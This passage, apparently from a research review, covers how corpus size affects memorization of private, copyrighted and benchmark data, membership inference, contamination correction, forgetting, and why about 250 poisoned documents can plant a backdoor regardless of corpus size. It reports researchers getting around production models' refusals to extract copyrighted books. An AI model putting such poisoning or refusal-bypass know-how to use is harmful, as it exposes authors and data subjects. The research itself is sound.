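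Whole languages can be exposed in the same way. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate a language with little text on the web. Governments already supply a large part of the web text in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Such articles aren't necessarily false, and their publishers may not be trying to influence language models. But if their share of the web in that language stays constant, crawling more of it won't dilute them.

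Censorship makes this worse by limiting the number of true documents. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data. They note that Russian law effectively criminalises dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web text on the subject mostly reflects one view. A larger crawl of the same sites would mostly add more text with that view. To correct the imbalance, the developers would have to find text written outside the reach of those laws or remove some of what they have.

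## Memorization of private, copyrighted and test data

A model has a limited number of parameters, and every document in the corpus influences them. A passage that appears only a few times should therefore be memorized less strongly when the corpus is larger, and the best experiment on the question confirmed this. But a larger corpus also contains more passages, often with more copies of each, and is usually used to train a larger model. The total amount of memorized text can therefore grow even if each passage becomes less likely to be memorized.

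### How researchers measure memorization

The simplest measure of memorization is loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Models usually have a lower loss on text they trained on than on similar new text, and loss can reveal differences too small to appear in a model's output.

Extraction is a stricter test. Researchers usually take 100 tokens from a training document, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The standard version always picks the most probable next token. Most products sample their tokens instead, so Hayes and colleagues proposed multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens to get the probability of the exact continuation,

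P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) used this measure and counted a passage as extracted if P was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which a model almost never assigns to text it hasn't memorized.

The basic membership inference attack classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. Researchers often report the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Membership inference can work even when extraction fails. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) could extract nothing from some small models, but a membership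 inference attack on them reached an F1 score of 0.97, where guessing gives about 0.5.

A model can also reproduce a text without having memorized it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000. Their stricter definition compares the model with a second model trained on the same data without that text. The text counts as memorized only once the first model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss the second model ever reaches. In their tests, mostly on artificial languages, measures based on recall alone greatly exaggerated memorization. But the models reached their best performance on new text only after memorizing some of the training text, so developers probably can't avoid memorization entirely.

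In 2022, Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text is repeated more often in training, and when the prompt is longer (summarized in Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026, *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*). Studies like this examine what a finished model has memorized, so they can't easily separate the effect of repeating a sentence from the effect of its simplicity. They also provide little evidence about corpus size when all the models share a corpus.

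### The same passages in two corpora

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, fixed this by planting the text themselves. They trained eight models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one whose training data included the planted text.

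The planted text covers three risks. For copyright, it includes passages from popular and unpopular books and from recent Wikipedia articles. For privacy, it includes chat logs, openings of court cases, and invented biographies with birthdays, email addresses and ID numbers. For test contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into the training data, it includes questions and answers from several standard tests. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the web text. Including all copies, the planted text totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

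With the number of copies held fixed, models trained on the larger corpus memorized an item less, on nearly all tasks and in all three areas. Simple backdoors are different, since a larger corpus barely weakens them. If n* in the formula n* = c × D^g × N^(−b) is the number of copies a model needs to memorize a passage, this result means that g is clearly above zero.

The experiment doesn't establish Wei and colleagues' further conclusion that memorization depends on an item's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, which would make g equal to 1. It used only two corpus sizes, a factor of five apart, and copy counts that mostly rise in steps of four. If g were 1, an item with 16 copies in the smaller corpus would be memorized to the same degree as one with 80 in the larger, but no item had 80 copies. An exponent of 0.7 would also produce weaker memorization in the larger corpus at every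 copy count.

How much a model seems to have memorized also depends on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, the loss on Wikipedia passages was significantly lower after 4 copies, but exact extraction showed a difference only from 16. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of it could work out the missing details almost every time, while an attacker with only the name did much worse. Results also varied by detail. The model could pick the right ID number from a list and could write it out when prompted with the rest of the biography, but it never produced one from the name alone. Wei and colleagues describe all their results as lower bounds because a better prompt might recover more.

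### Early and late in training

Spreading the same number of copies over a larger corpus also puts them further apart. With 16 copies, the average gap is about 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger one, so the model has more time to forget each copy before it trains on the next.

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, confining the planted text to one half or one quarter of training. The results suggest that forgetting strongly affects what the final model retains. Their tests found no memorization in the final model when the text appeared only in the first quarter. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. During training, memorization of items with 256 copies rose while the copies were arriving, peaked when they stopped and then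 declined.

The last quarter of pretraining had the strongest effect even though the learning rate was low, falling from about 23% to 10% of its peak under the published schedule. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, however, poison at the end had little effect once the learning rate had dropped. These results don't directly conflict, because a quarter of a pretraining run is much longer than the end of a fine-tuning run.

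Many developers save high-quality data for the end of pretraining. If that data includes copyrighted books or articles, the model is trained on them at the point where it retains the most. But the timing runs used only the smaller model and the smaller corpus, so nobody knows how long a much larger model would take to forget.

### Model size and membership inference

The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter ones at the same number of copies. The clearest published numbers come from membership inference. The table gives the AUC of the basic loss attack on models trained on 500 billion tokens.

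| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | MMLU questions, 1B | MMLU questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

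A single copy in 500 billion tokens is almost undetectable. The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on the planted text, scores between 0.489 and 0.522 on the same single-copy items, so most of the small differences from 0.5 in the first row could be noise. At 64 copies, nearly every item is detectable in the larger model.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of b, which measures how many fewer copies a larger model needs. For book passages, 16 copies in the larger model are about as detectable as 64 in the smaller one (0.732 and 0.730). The match is also close for biographies, while for MMLU questions the larger model needs less than a quarter of the copies. The larger model has 6.9 times as many parameters (the actual counts are 8.3 billion and 1.2 billion). If a quarter of the copies is enough at that size, then 6.9^b = 4 and b is about 0.7.

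That would cancel most of the benefit of dilution when developers enlarge the model and the corpus together. Suppose both grow a hundredfold and g is 1. With a fixed model, a passage would need 100 times as many copies to be equally exposed, but with the larger model it would need only about four times as many, since 100^(1 − 0.7) is about 4. If g is below 0.7, it would need fewer copies than before. Two model sizes and one kind of attack are weak evidence for an exponent, but every study of model size since 2022 has found an effect in the same direction.

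The weak results in the first row of the table don't seem to be due only to the simplicity of the attacks. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something close to a best-case attack on the same models. They compared the perturbed model with its standard twin, which a real attacker would not have. The AUC was still only 0.53 to 0.56 on test questions that appeared once in the training data. So it seems hard to tell from a model of this kind whether it trained on a particular document once.

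Earlier membership inference attacks often appeared to succeed because the training texts differed from the outside texts in other ways. One widely used benchmark took older Wikipedia articles as training texts and newer ones as outside texts, so an attack could separate them by date alone. When researchers used randomly chosen texts instead, most attacks did only slightly better than guessing. *Hubble* avoids this problem by randomly selecting which of its planted items went into training.

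### Test questions in the training data

Test questions that leak into the training data make a model look more capable than it is. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that even one copy of the test questions raised accuracy on three of their benchmarks in the 1-billion- or 8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. They also report that their dilution result extends work by Bordt and colleagues (2025), who showed that contamination has less effect as the training corpus grows.

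The models mostly learned the leaked answers and nothing more general. Apart from small gains on two benchmarks, they did no better on unleaked questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, each question has a partner with slightly different wording and the opposite answer. Models trained on one question did worse on its partner than on unrelated new questions. Changing the format, for example from filling in a blank to multiple choice, could also turn the advantage on leaked questions into a disadvantage. A contaminated score may therefore be of very little use for predicting how a model would do on the same task in practice.

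Developers could try to correct such scores. Wei, Li and colleagues propose deliberately adding some test questions to the training data, a known number of times each, to learn how the model's loss changes when it has seen a question. They then estimate the clean score as the average over all questions of

P(leaked) × P(correct without the leak) + (1 − P(leaked)) × y

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. A second model that judges the difficulty of the questions can supply the estimate of P(correct without the leak).

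Dropping leaked questions from a test can still leave a model's score too high if those questions were harder than the rest. Suppose 30 of the hardest questions on a 100-question test have leaked. Without the leak, the model would have answered 9 of those 30 and 51 of the other 70 correctly, for a true score of 60%. With the leak, it answers all 30 correctly and scores 81%. Dropping the leaked questions leaves 51 out of 70, or 73%. The formula counts each leaked question as 0.3 of a correct answer, which recovers the true 60% if its two probabilities are accurate.

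In simulations, about 10 planted examples were enough to calibrate the simple detectors, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked in place of test questions. The practical detectors were barely better than chance when a question had leaked only once, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.56, but their AUC was close to 1 for questions with 64 or 256 copies.

A larger corpus therefore dilutes each leaked copy, but the number of copies may grow too, since popular benchmarks spread across the web. Rewording makes copies harder to count. Researchers have searched the Olmo 3 corpus for *soft contamination*, training text with the same meaning as a test question but different words. How much soft contamination matters in pretraining is uncertain. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models on reworded MMLU questions, the models answered the original questions no better than chance.

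### A limit on how much a model can store

Morris and colleagues offer an explanation for dilution in terms of storage. They measure memorization by compression. If a text can be encoded in fewer bits with the trained model than with a good general model of the language, the trained model has stored the difference.

To find the limit on how much a model can memorize, the researchers trained small models on sequences of random tokens. These contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement had to come from memorization. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, or 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. As the researchers added sequences, the total number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

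Across models, the memorization limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Most experiments used a 16-bit number format, for which the tables give an average of 3.51 bits and a range of 2.9 to 3.9 for individual models. Storing each parameter in 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because better training might let the models memorize more. An earlier estimate, made with a different method, was about 2 bits per parameter.

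At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits. Divided equally across the training corpus, that is 0.29 bits per token for 100 billion tokens, 0.06 for 500 billion and 0.002 for 15 trillion. The estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model 400 times as large is a considerable extrapolation.

The account works well for ordinary text that appears once. On deduplicated web text, the amount stored about each passage fell as the training set grew. With enough data, Morris and colleagues could extract training passages no more often than passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from predictable text. They also fitted a curve for membership inference and tested it on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured scores of 0.53 to 0.55 where the curve predicted 0.55,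 and 0.96 to 0.98 where it predicted 0.95. The curve was less accurate in the middle, where it predicted 0.75 and they measured 0.66 and 0.71. When extended to models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, the curve predicts that the basic attack does no better than guessing on an average text.

But models don't divide their capacity equally among documents, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Suppose a model that hasn't memorized a novel predicts it with a perplexity of 10. Each token then carries about 3.3 bits of new information (the base-2 logarithm of 10), and a novel of 100,000 tokens carries about 330,000 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model could hold almost 87,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. The capacity limit prevents a model from memorizing most of a large corpus, but leaves plenty of room for the texts that appear most often in its training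 data.

### Copies, near-copies and repeated passes

Because a single copy leaves only a weak trace, deduplication should be an effective protection, and Wei, Godbole and colleagues recommend it together with dilution. The web contains many copies, and more than half of the raw pages that Reflection started with for Beam were exact duplicates.

Repeated data can also hurt model performance, which gives developers a reason to deduplicate besides privacy. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports experiments in which repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens. At the most damaging repeat count, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition using about 67% of the compute. The damage was worst at intermediate repeat counts, while repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set very often did less harm.

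Deduplication can miss passages that carry the same information in different words, such as news reports about the same person. In one pair of *Hubble* models, each copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. An attacker who knew everything except one detail could still pick that detail from a list 89% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 100% when the copies were identical. An attacker who knew only the name did better with paraphrases than with identical copies when there were many copies, probably because varied wording leads the model to learn the fact itself rather than one sentence. Removing near-identical pages therefore protects private information less than the drop in verbatim memorization would suggest.

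Developers also reintroduce copies when they repeat their best material during training, as Reflection and Ettinger and colleagues did. Adding new text increases D and lowers the share of any existing passage. A second pass over the same text doubles D but also doubles the number of times the model sees each passage, so each passage's share stays the same. Memorization then stays level only if g is 1, and increases if g is lower. A larger token count alone therefore doesn't show that anything was diluted.

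### Extracting whole books

Books are the hardest test of dilution because models trained on trillions of tokens have memorized some of them almost completely. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they calculated the probability that a model would complete it exactly.

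Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized some books almost entirely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given the first few words of the *Harry Potter* novel's first chapter, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could therefore store less than 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with 0.29 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger model could still memorize a few books completely if it stored almost nothing about most other text.

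Models probably memorize famous books better mainly because those books appear on the web many times, in full and in quotations. In *Hubble*, where passages from popular and unpopular books had the same numbers of copies, the smaller models memorized both kinds equally well and the larger ones memorized the popular passages only slightly better. Cooper and colleagues say that why models memorize some texts is not fully understood, and the number of times *Harry Potter* appears in the Llama training data is not public.

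Commercial products have safeguards against reproducing long passages, but these don't remove the text from the model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four products in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first *Harry Potter* novel they recovered almost word for word in one run with each product.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to get around refusals |
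|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The researchers used different settings for each product, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorized. A low figure may reflect persistent refusal, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that models can store books that they refuse to recite when asked directly. *Harry Potter* is also an extreme case. It was an obvious candidate because Cooper and colleagues had already found that Llama had memorized much of it. Across eleven books under copyright, most experiments recovered 10% of the text or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of them.

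These measurements have legal consequences. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the courts in the first two US rulings held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. A German court has ruled that text memorized inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that decision was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. An average extraction rate is of little use in such cases because copyright claims concern particular works. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that parties in litigation don't always check whether the evidence they cite comes from a valid extraction procedure, and sets out conditions under which a model's output counts as proof of memorization.

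### Can the total still rise?

The advice to dilute assumes that the sensitive text stays fixed while the rest of the corpus grows. That was true in *Hubble* because the researchers planted the text themselves. In a web crawl, the extra pages contain more private and copyrighted material. For example, if a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 1,000 sensitive records with 16 copies each and grows to 500 billion tokens, the added text would contain sensitive records too.

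| What the extra text contains | Sensitive records | Copies of each | Memorization of each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive records | 1,000 | 16 | falls |
| New records at the same rate | 5,000 | 16 | falls |
| More copies of the old records | 1,000 | 80 | unchanged if g = 1, rises if g is lower |

Only the first case is sure to reduce the total. In the second, the number of memorized records falls only if the fraction memorized drops by more than a factor of five. A larger model raises the last column in every row. Real crawls probably mix the second and third cases, since they add new people and books as well as more copies of those already in the corpus.

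Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from six families whose training data is public, prompting each with 32 tokens and checking whether it reproduced the next 32. In the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same corpus, the largest model (12 billion parameters) reproduced 10,647 of the sampled sequences and the smallest (160 million) reproduced 2,278. A 75-fold increase in size therefore produced less than five times as much memorized text. Larger models also memorized relatively more prose and less code, so the increase matters more for copyright and privacy.

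Between Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, the corpus grew and the memorization rate fell, but Chen and colleagues report that the total number of memorized sequences rose. Their raw counts don't show this, because they sampled up to 300,000 sequences from each source and Olmo 3 has more than three times as many sources. The rates are a better guide. If every listed source supplied a full sample, the 7-billion-parameter models reproduced about 1.4% of sequences for Olmo 2 and 1.1% for Olmo 3. Multiplying these rates by the corpus sizes, about 4 trillion and 6 trillion tokens, suggests that the total rose by perhaps a fifth. This estimate is very rough because the samples give small sources the same weight as large ones, and the two families also differ in filtering, architecture and training.

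Differences between model families are often much larger than this. Chen and colleagues found rates that varied by up to a factor of 100. The highest, nearly 10%, was in StarCoder, which was trained only on code. The content of a corpus and the way developers clean it can easily matter more than its size.

In the *Hubble* conference slides, Jia, Neiswanger and colleagues (2026) present dilution as a best practice and state that "models trained on large corpora don't memorize rare information". This is a fair summary for information that is rare, such as an email address on a single page. It is less reassuring for a person whose details appear on dozens of sites, and Llama 3.1 70B memorized text from *Harry Potter* despite its large training corpus. Dilution is a useful side effect of training on more text, but it is a poor reason to collect more, because the new text may contain as much sensitive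 material as it dilutes. Removing duplicates is more direct because it leaves fewer copies of the passages most at risk without adding new text.

Developers can't yet rely on removing memorized text after training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues tested three unlearning methods, which adjust a trained model to make it forget chosen text, on book passages and biographies that each had 256 copies in the training data. All three methods reduced memorization of the targeted text, but also of similar passages the model was supposed to retain. None brought the model close to one never trained on the targets while leaving the rest intact.

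## How models learn rare patterns, and why some threats are diluted

Around 250 documents plant a gibberish backdoor regardless of corpus size, yet a model memorizes a passage less when the same number of copies appears in a larger corpus. In both cases the model learns something rare from a fixed number of examples, so it isn't obvious why clean text should dilute the passage but not the backdoor.

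Much of the conflict comes from differences in experimental design. In the main backdoor runs, the model grew with the corpus, while the memorization experiments compared corpora at a fixed model size. Some disagreement remains even at a fixed model size. Backdoors could plausibly fade more slowly than memorized text, but nobody has shown why they would.

### Growing the model along with the corpus

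Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried both designs on the same kind of text in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They planted up to 144 copies of each benchmark question in the training data of models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. They compared each model's accuracy on the planted questions with its accuracy on similar questions it had never trained on.

At a fixed model size, adding training text diluted the copied questions. A 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text did 18 percentage points better on questions with 12 copies. At 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the advantage was too small to detect. Increasing the model size made the copies matter more. On a corpus of 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20.

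When model and corpus grew together at the Chinchilla ratio, dilution didn't win. The table shows the advantage on planted questions in percentage points.

| Model size | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

The last column falls because every model answers about 95% of those questions correctly, while the larger models do better on the unseen ones. With 4 or 12 copies, the advantage at least doubled from the smallest model to the largest, even though the corpus grew about 13-fold. So in this design, benchmark questions behave much like the gibberish backdoor, where a fixed number of poisoned examples keeps its effect. Souly and colleagues suggest the same kind of cancellation for backdoors.

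The real disagreement is therefore about g, the exponent for corpus size at a fixed model size in n* = c × D^g × N^(−b), which looks close to zero for gibberish and clearly positive for memorized text. Differences in the range of training data tested can't fully explain this. The gibberish runs stopped at twice the Chinchilla amount, and the dilution that Bordt and colleagues measured lies beyond that, but the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* models showed dilution between roughly 0.6 and 3 times the Chinchilla amount, which overlaps the gibberish runs.

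### What a model forgets between exposures

Dilution at a fixed model size seems to be mostly forgetting. In another run, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of training, then continued on clean text. After training on another five times the Chinchilla amount of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. The new text mattered, because when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the model never fully forgot the questions.

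They also gave the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo four copies of several benchmarks partway through its training, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 points. After 25,000 more training steps, 87% of that gain was gone. A 1-billion-parameter version forgot along almost the same curve but about 5.9 times as fast, matching the ratio of the two models' sizes. If this holds generally, the time a model takes to forget grows in proportion to its number of parameters.

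Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learn and forget individual facts. They resumed training OLMo models from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects into the training data. Some passages appeared once. Others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. At every step, they measured the probability the model assigned to a phrase that completed a sentence about the passage.

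Each exposure raised the log probability of the phrase, which then fell until the next exposure. The model learned a fact when these small gains accumulated faster than they faded. The loss grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, each tenfold increase in training since the last exposure removed another 14 to 26% of the original gain, and gains from paraphrased passages mostly faded a little more slowly than gains from identical ones.

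Extending these lines to zero suggests that the gain would disappear after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the range is 13 to 135 billion, leaving out an early checkpoint whose training was unstable. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can never learn a fact whose appearances are further apart than this interval, however long it trains. This relies on a long extrapolation, because they followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. The predicted time to complete forgetting also depends on training settings, and it fell by a factor of dozens when they cut the batch size to a sixteenth.

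Part of the forgetting is built into the optimizer. Under weight decay, a standard setting, each step multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below 1, so the contribution of an old update shrinks by

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

over T later steps, where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the weight decay. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot faster than this product shrinks, at all four values of λ they tried. By their calculation, the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training have no direct weight in the finished model. For Llama 3 405B the figure is the first 10%, assuming its developers set λ to 0.1. Old updates can still matter indirectly, because they influenced where training went next.

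In the same way, weight decay shrinks what a model learned from a poisoned document, so the model can forget a backdoor even if clean text never mentions its trigger.

### A simple model of exposure and forgetting

A toy calculation shows how one process can produce both a constant count and a constant share. It is an illustration, not a fitted theory. Suppose a model meets the same pattern n times at even intervals across a corpus of D tokens. Each exposure adds 1 to the strength of the pattern, and the strength decays at a rate k per token. The exposures are D/n tokens apart, so at the end of training the last one still counts for 1, the one before it for exp(−kD/n), and so on. Adding them up gives

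strength = (1 − exp(−kD)) / (1 − exp(−kD/n))

If forgetting is slow, so that kD is much smaller than 1, the strength is about n, so it depends on the count and hardly on D. If forgetting is fast, but the gap between exposures is still short compared with 1/k, the strength is about n/(kD), so it depends on the share, n/D.

The table uses 250 exposures and a corpus that grows from 100 to 500 billion tokens. The last column gives the number of exposures needed to restore the original strength.

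| k per token | Strength at 100 billion | Strength at 500 billion | Exposures needed at 500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 238 | 197 | about 300 |
| 2 × 10^−11 | 109 | 25.5 | about 1,080 |
| 10^−10 | 25.5 | 5.5 | about 1,250 |

The decay rate in the middle row is close to a measured one. OLMo lost 87% of its benchmark gain over 25,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens at the batch size Chang and colleagues report. If the decay is exponential, k is about 2 × 10^−11. At this rate, a corpus five times larger needs more than four times as many exposures, so g is about 0.9.

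A forgetting curve more realistic than the exponential one gives a similar answer. If the gain from each exposure falls by a quarter of its initial value with every tenfold increase in time and reaches zero after 100 billion tokens, as in one of the OLMo-7B settings, the gains from 250 exposures add up to about 28 at 100 billion tokens and 6 at 500 billion. Both totals are close to the figures in the bottom row.

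If forgetting time grows in proportion to model size, k is proportional to 1/N, and kD depends only on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. The toy model predicts that a fixed number of examples will have the same effect if developers hold that ratio constant, and a weaker effect if they train a model of the same size on more tokens. Bordt and colleagues found roughly this pattern for benchmark questions.

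This model doesn't fit the gibberish backdoor unless the backdoor fades more slowly than the OLMo rate predicts. Scaled to a 600-million-parameter model, that rate is 2.2 × 10^−10 per token. In the densest backdoor run at that size, a poisoned document arrived every 12 million tokens, and gibberish began after at least 150 of them, at a strength of about 124. In the sparsest run, a document arrived every 96 million tokens, so the strength could never have passed 47, yet the backdoor still worked.

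The two runs can have the same threshold only if k is at most about 5 × 10^−11, less than a quarter of the rate for benchmark questions. This estimate uses onsets read off a chart, so the factor of four is approximate.

Even this slower rate makes a large difference when extrapolated. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, far beyond the Chinchilla ratio, planting the gibberish backdoor would take about 8,000 documents if k were at its upper limit and fell in proportion to model size. A power law with g = 0.2, the upper limit from the same runs, gives about 600, starting from 250 at the Chinchilla ratio. If there is no forgetting, 250 are still enough. The existing experiments can't distinguish these cases because they cover only a fourfold range of corpus size.

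### Rare sequences that need fewer presentations

In the toy model, every exposure adds the same amount. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that later exposures can add much more. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The sequences contained no patterns, so the models could predict them only by memorizing them. The sequences' frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common sequence appears a tenth as often as the most common one. A sequence counted as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

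Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations. Let k now be a sequence's rank, with 1 the most common. The number of presentations needed fell as k^(−0.7) in 12-layer models and as k^(−0.85) in one-layer models, so a sequence with ten times the rank needed about a fifth as many in 12-layer models and a seventh as many in one-layer models. The exponent was the same at every model size, but the trend extended to rarer sequences in larger models.

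Models reached the rare sequences later in training, after they had become better at memorizing in general; the sequences themselves weren't easier. Nguyen and colleagues call this improvement meta-memorization. To test for it, they replaced all the sequences with new ones halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some sequences from a single presentation.

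The reason seems to be that the network's attention and feedforward layers learned different things. The attention layers learned a general way to identify a sequence from its first bits, which also worked for new sequences. The feedforward layers stored the sequences themselves. By the end of training, a one-layer model had completely forgotten the original set, but putting its old feedforward layers back raised its accuracy on that set above chance.

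Taken literally, the exponents imply an extreme result for corpus size. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that is ten times as rare needs only a fifth as many presentations to be memorized. Those presentations come a tenth as often, so the model memorizes the sequence about twice as late. Doubling the training time therefore cuts the presentations needed to a fifth, which makes g about −2.3. For the one-layer models, g would be −5.7.

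Nothing like this appears in language models. Chang and colleagues found that an exposure added no more after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, though it did add more in the larger model. The two findings may be compatible if language models learn the reusable part well before 170 billion tokens and then stop improving, since Nguyen and colleagues started from untrained networks, which still had that part to learn. This is a guess, and testing it would require much earlier checkpoints.

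The image-classification result points in the same direction. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on between a sixteenth and all of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled pictures. In some runs they assigned the labels at random, and in others they also replaced the pictures with random pixels. The number of times a network had to go through the data to reach 95% training accuracy was close to

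presentations per example = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. The value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, while a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. With random labels, the curve gives about 59 presentations per image for the smallest set and 36 for the largest.

The formula may explain why unrelated examples help each other, which is otherwise surprising. Multiplying it by *n* gives *a* × *n* + *b* presentations in total, which looks like a fixed number for each image plus a one-time total of about 75,000, or 600 training steps, for the whole dataset. A bigger dataset spreads those 75,000 presentations over more images. Once *n* is large, each image needs about *a* presentations, and adding more data no longer reduces that number. On this reading, which Attri and Guth don't propose, the result supports a constant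 count rather than one that keeps falling.

They don't identify a mechanism. The benefit also depends on the training recipe. When they raised the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, the networks failed to memorize the larger sets of random pixels within the 100 passes allowed.

### A frequency below which repetition fails

Sometimes a model learns nothing from a very large number of exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text in varying proportions. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, with wording that changed at each exposure.

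A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the training text or less, and its accuracy began to climb only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training didn't help below the threshold. At a 20% share, the smaller model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still couldn't recall them.

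This experiment shows both regimes of the toy model. When biographies made up more than 40% of the text, the training time needed to learn them was inversely proportional to their share, so the model needed a constant number of exposures. At lower shares, the training time grew exponentially or faster as the share fell, and the number of exposures needed also grew.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. A model has room for a limited amount of information, and training favours whatever reduces the prediction error most per bit stored. A fact that makes up a fraction f of the training text repays the space it takes at a rate proportional to f. The competing use of that space is better prediction of ordinary web text. They fitted the error on web text as

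error = C + A × N^(−0.283)

so the benefit of a little more capacity falls as N^(−1.283), the slope of this curve. A fact is worth storing only if f is above that level. The required frequency should therefore fall as N^(−1.283), and in an experiment with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency it fell as N^(−1.152). A model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

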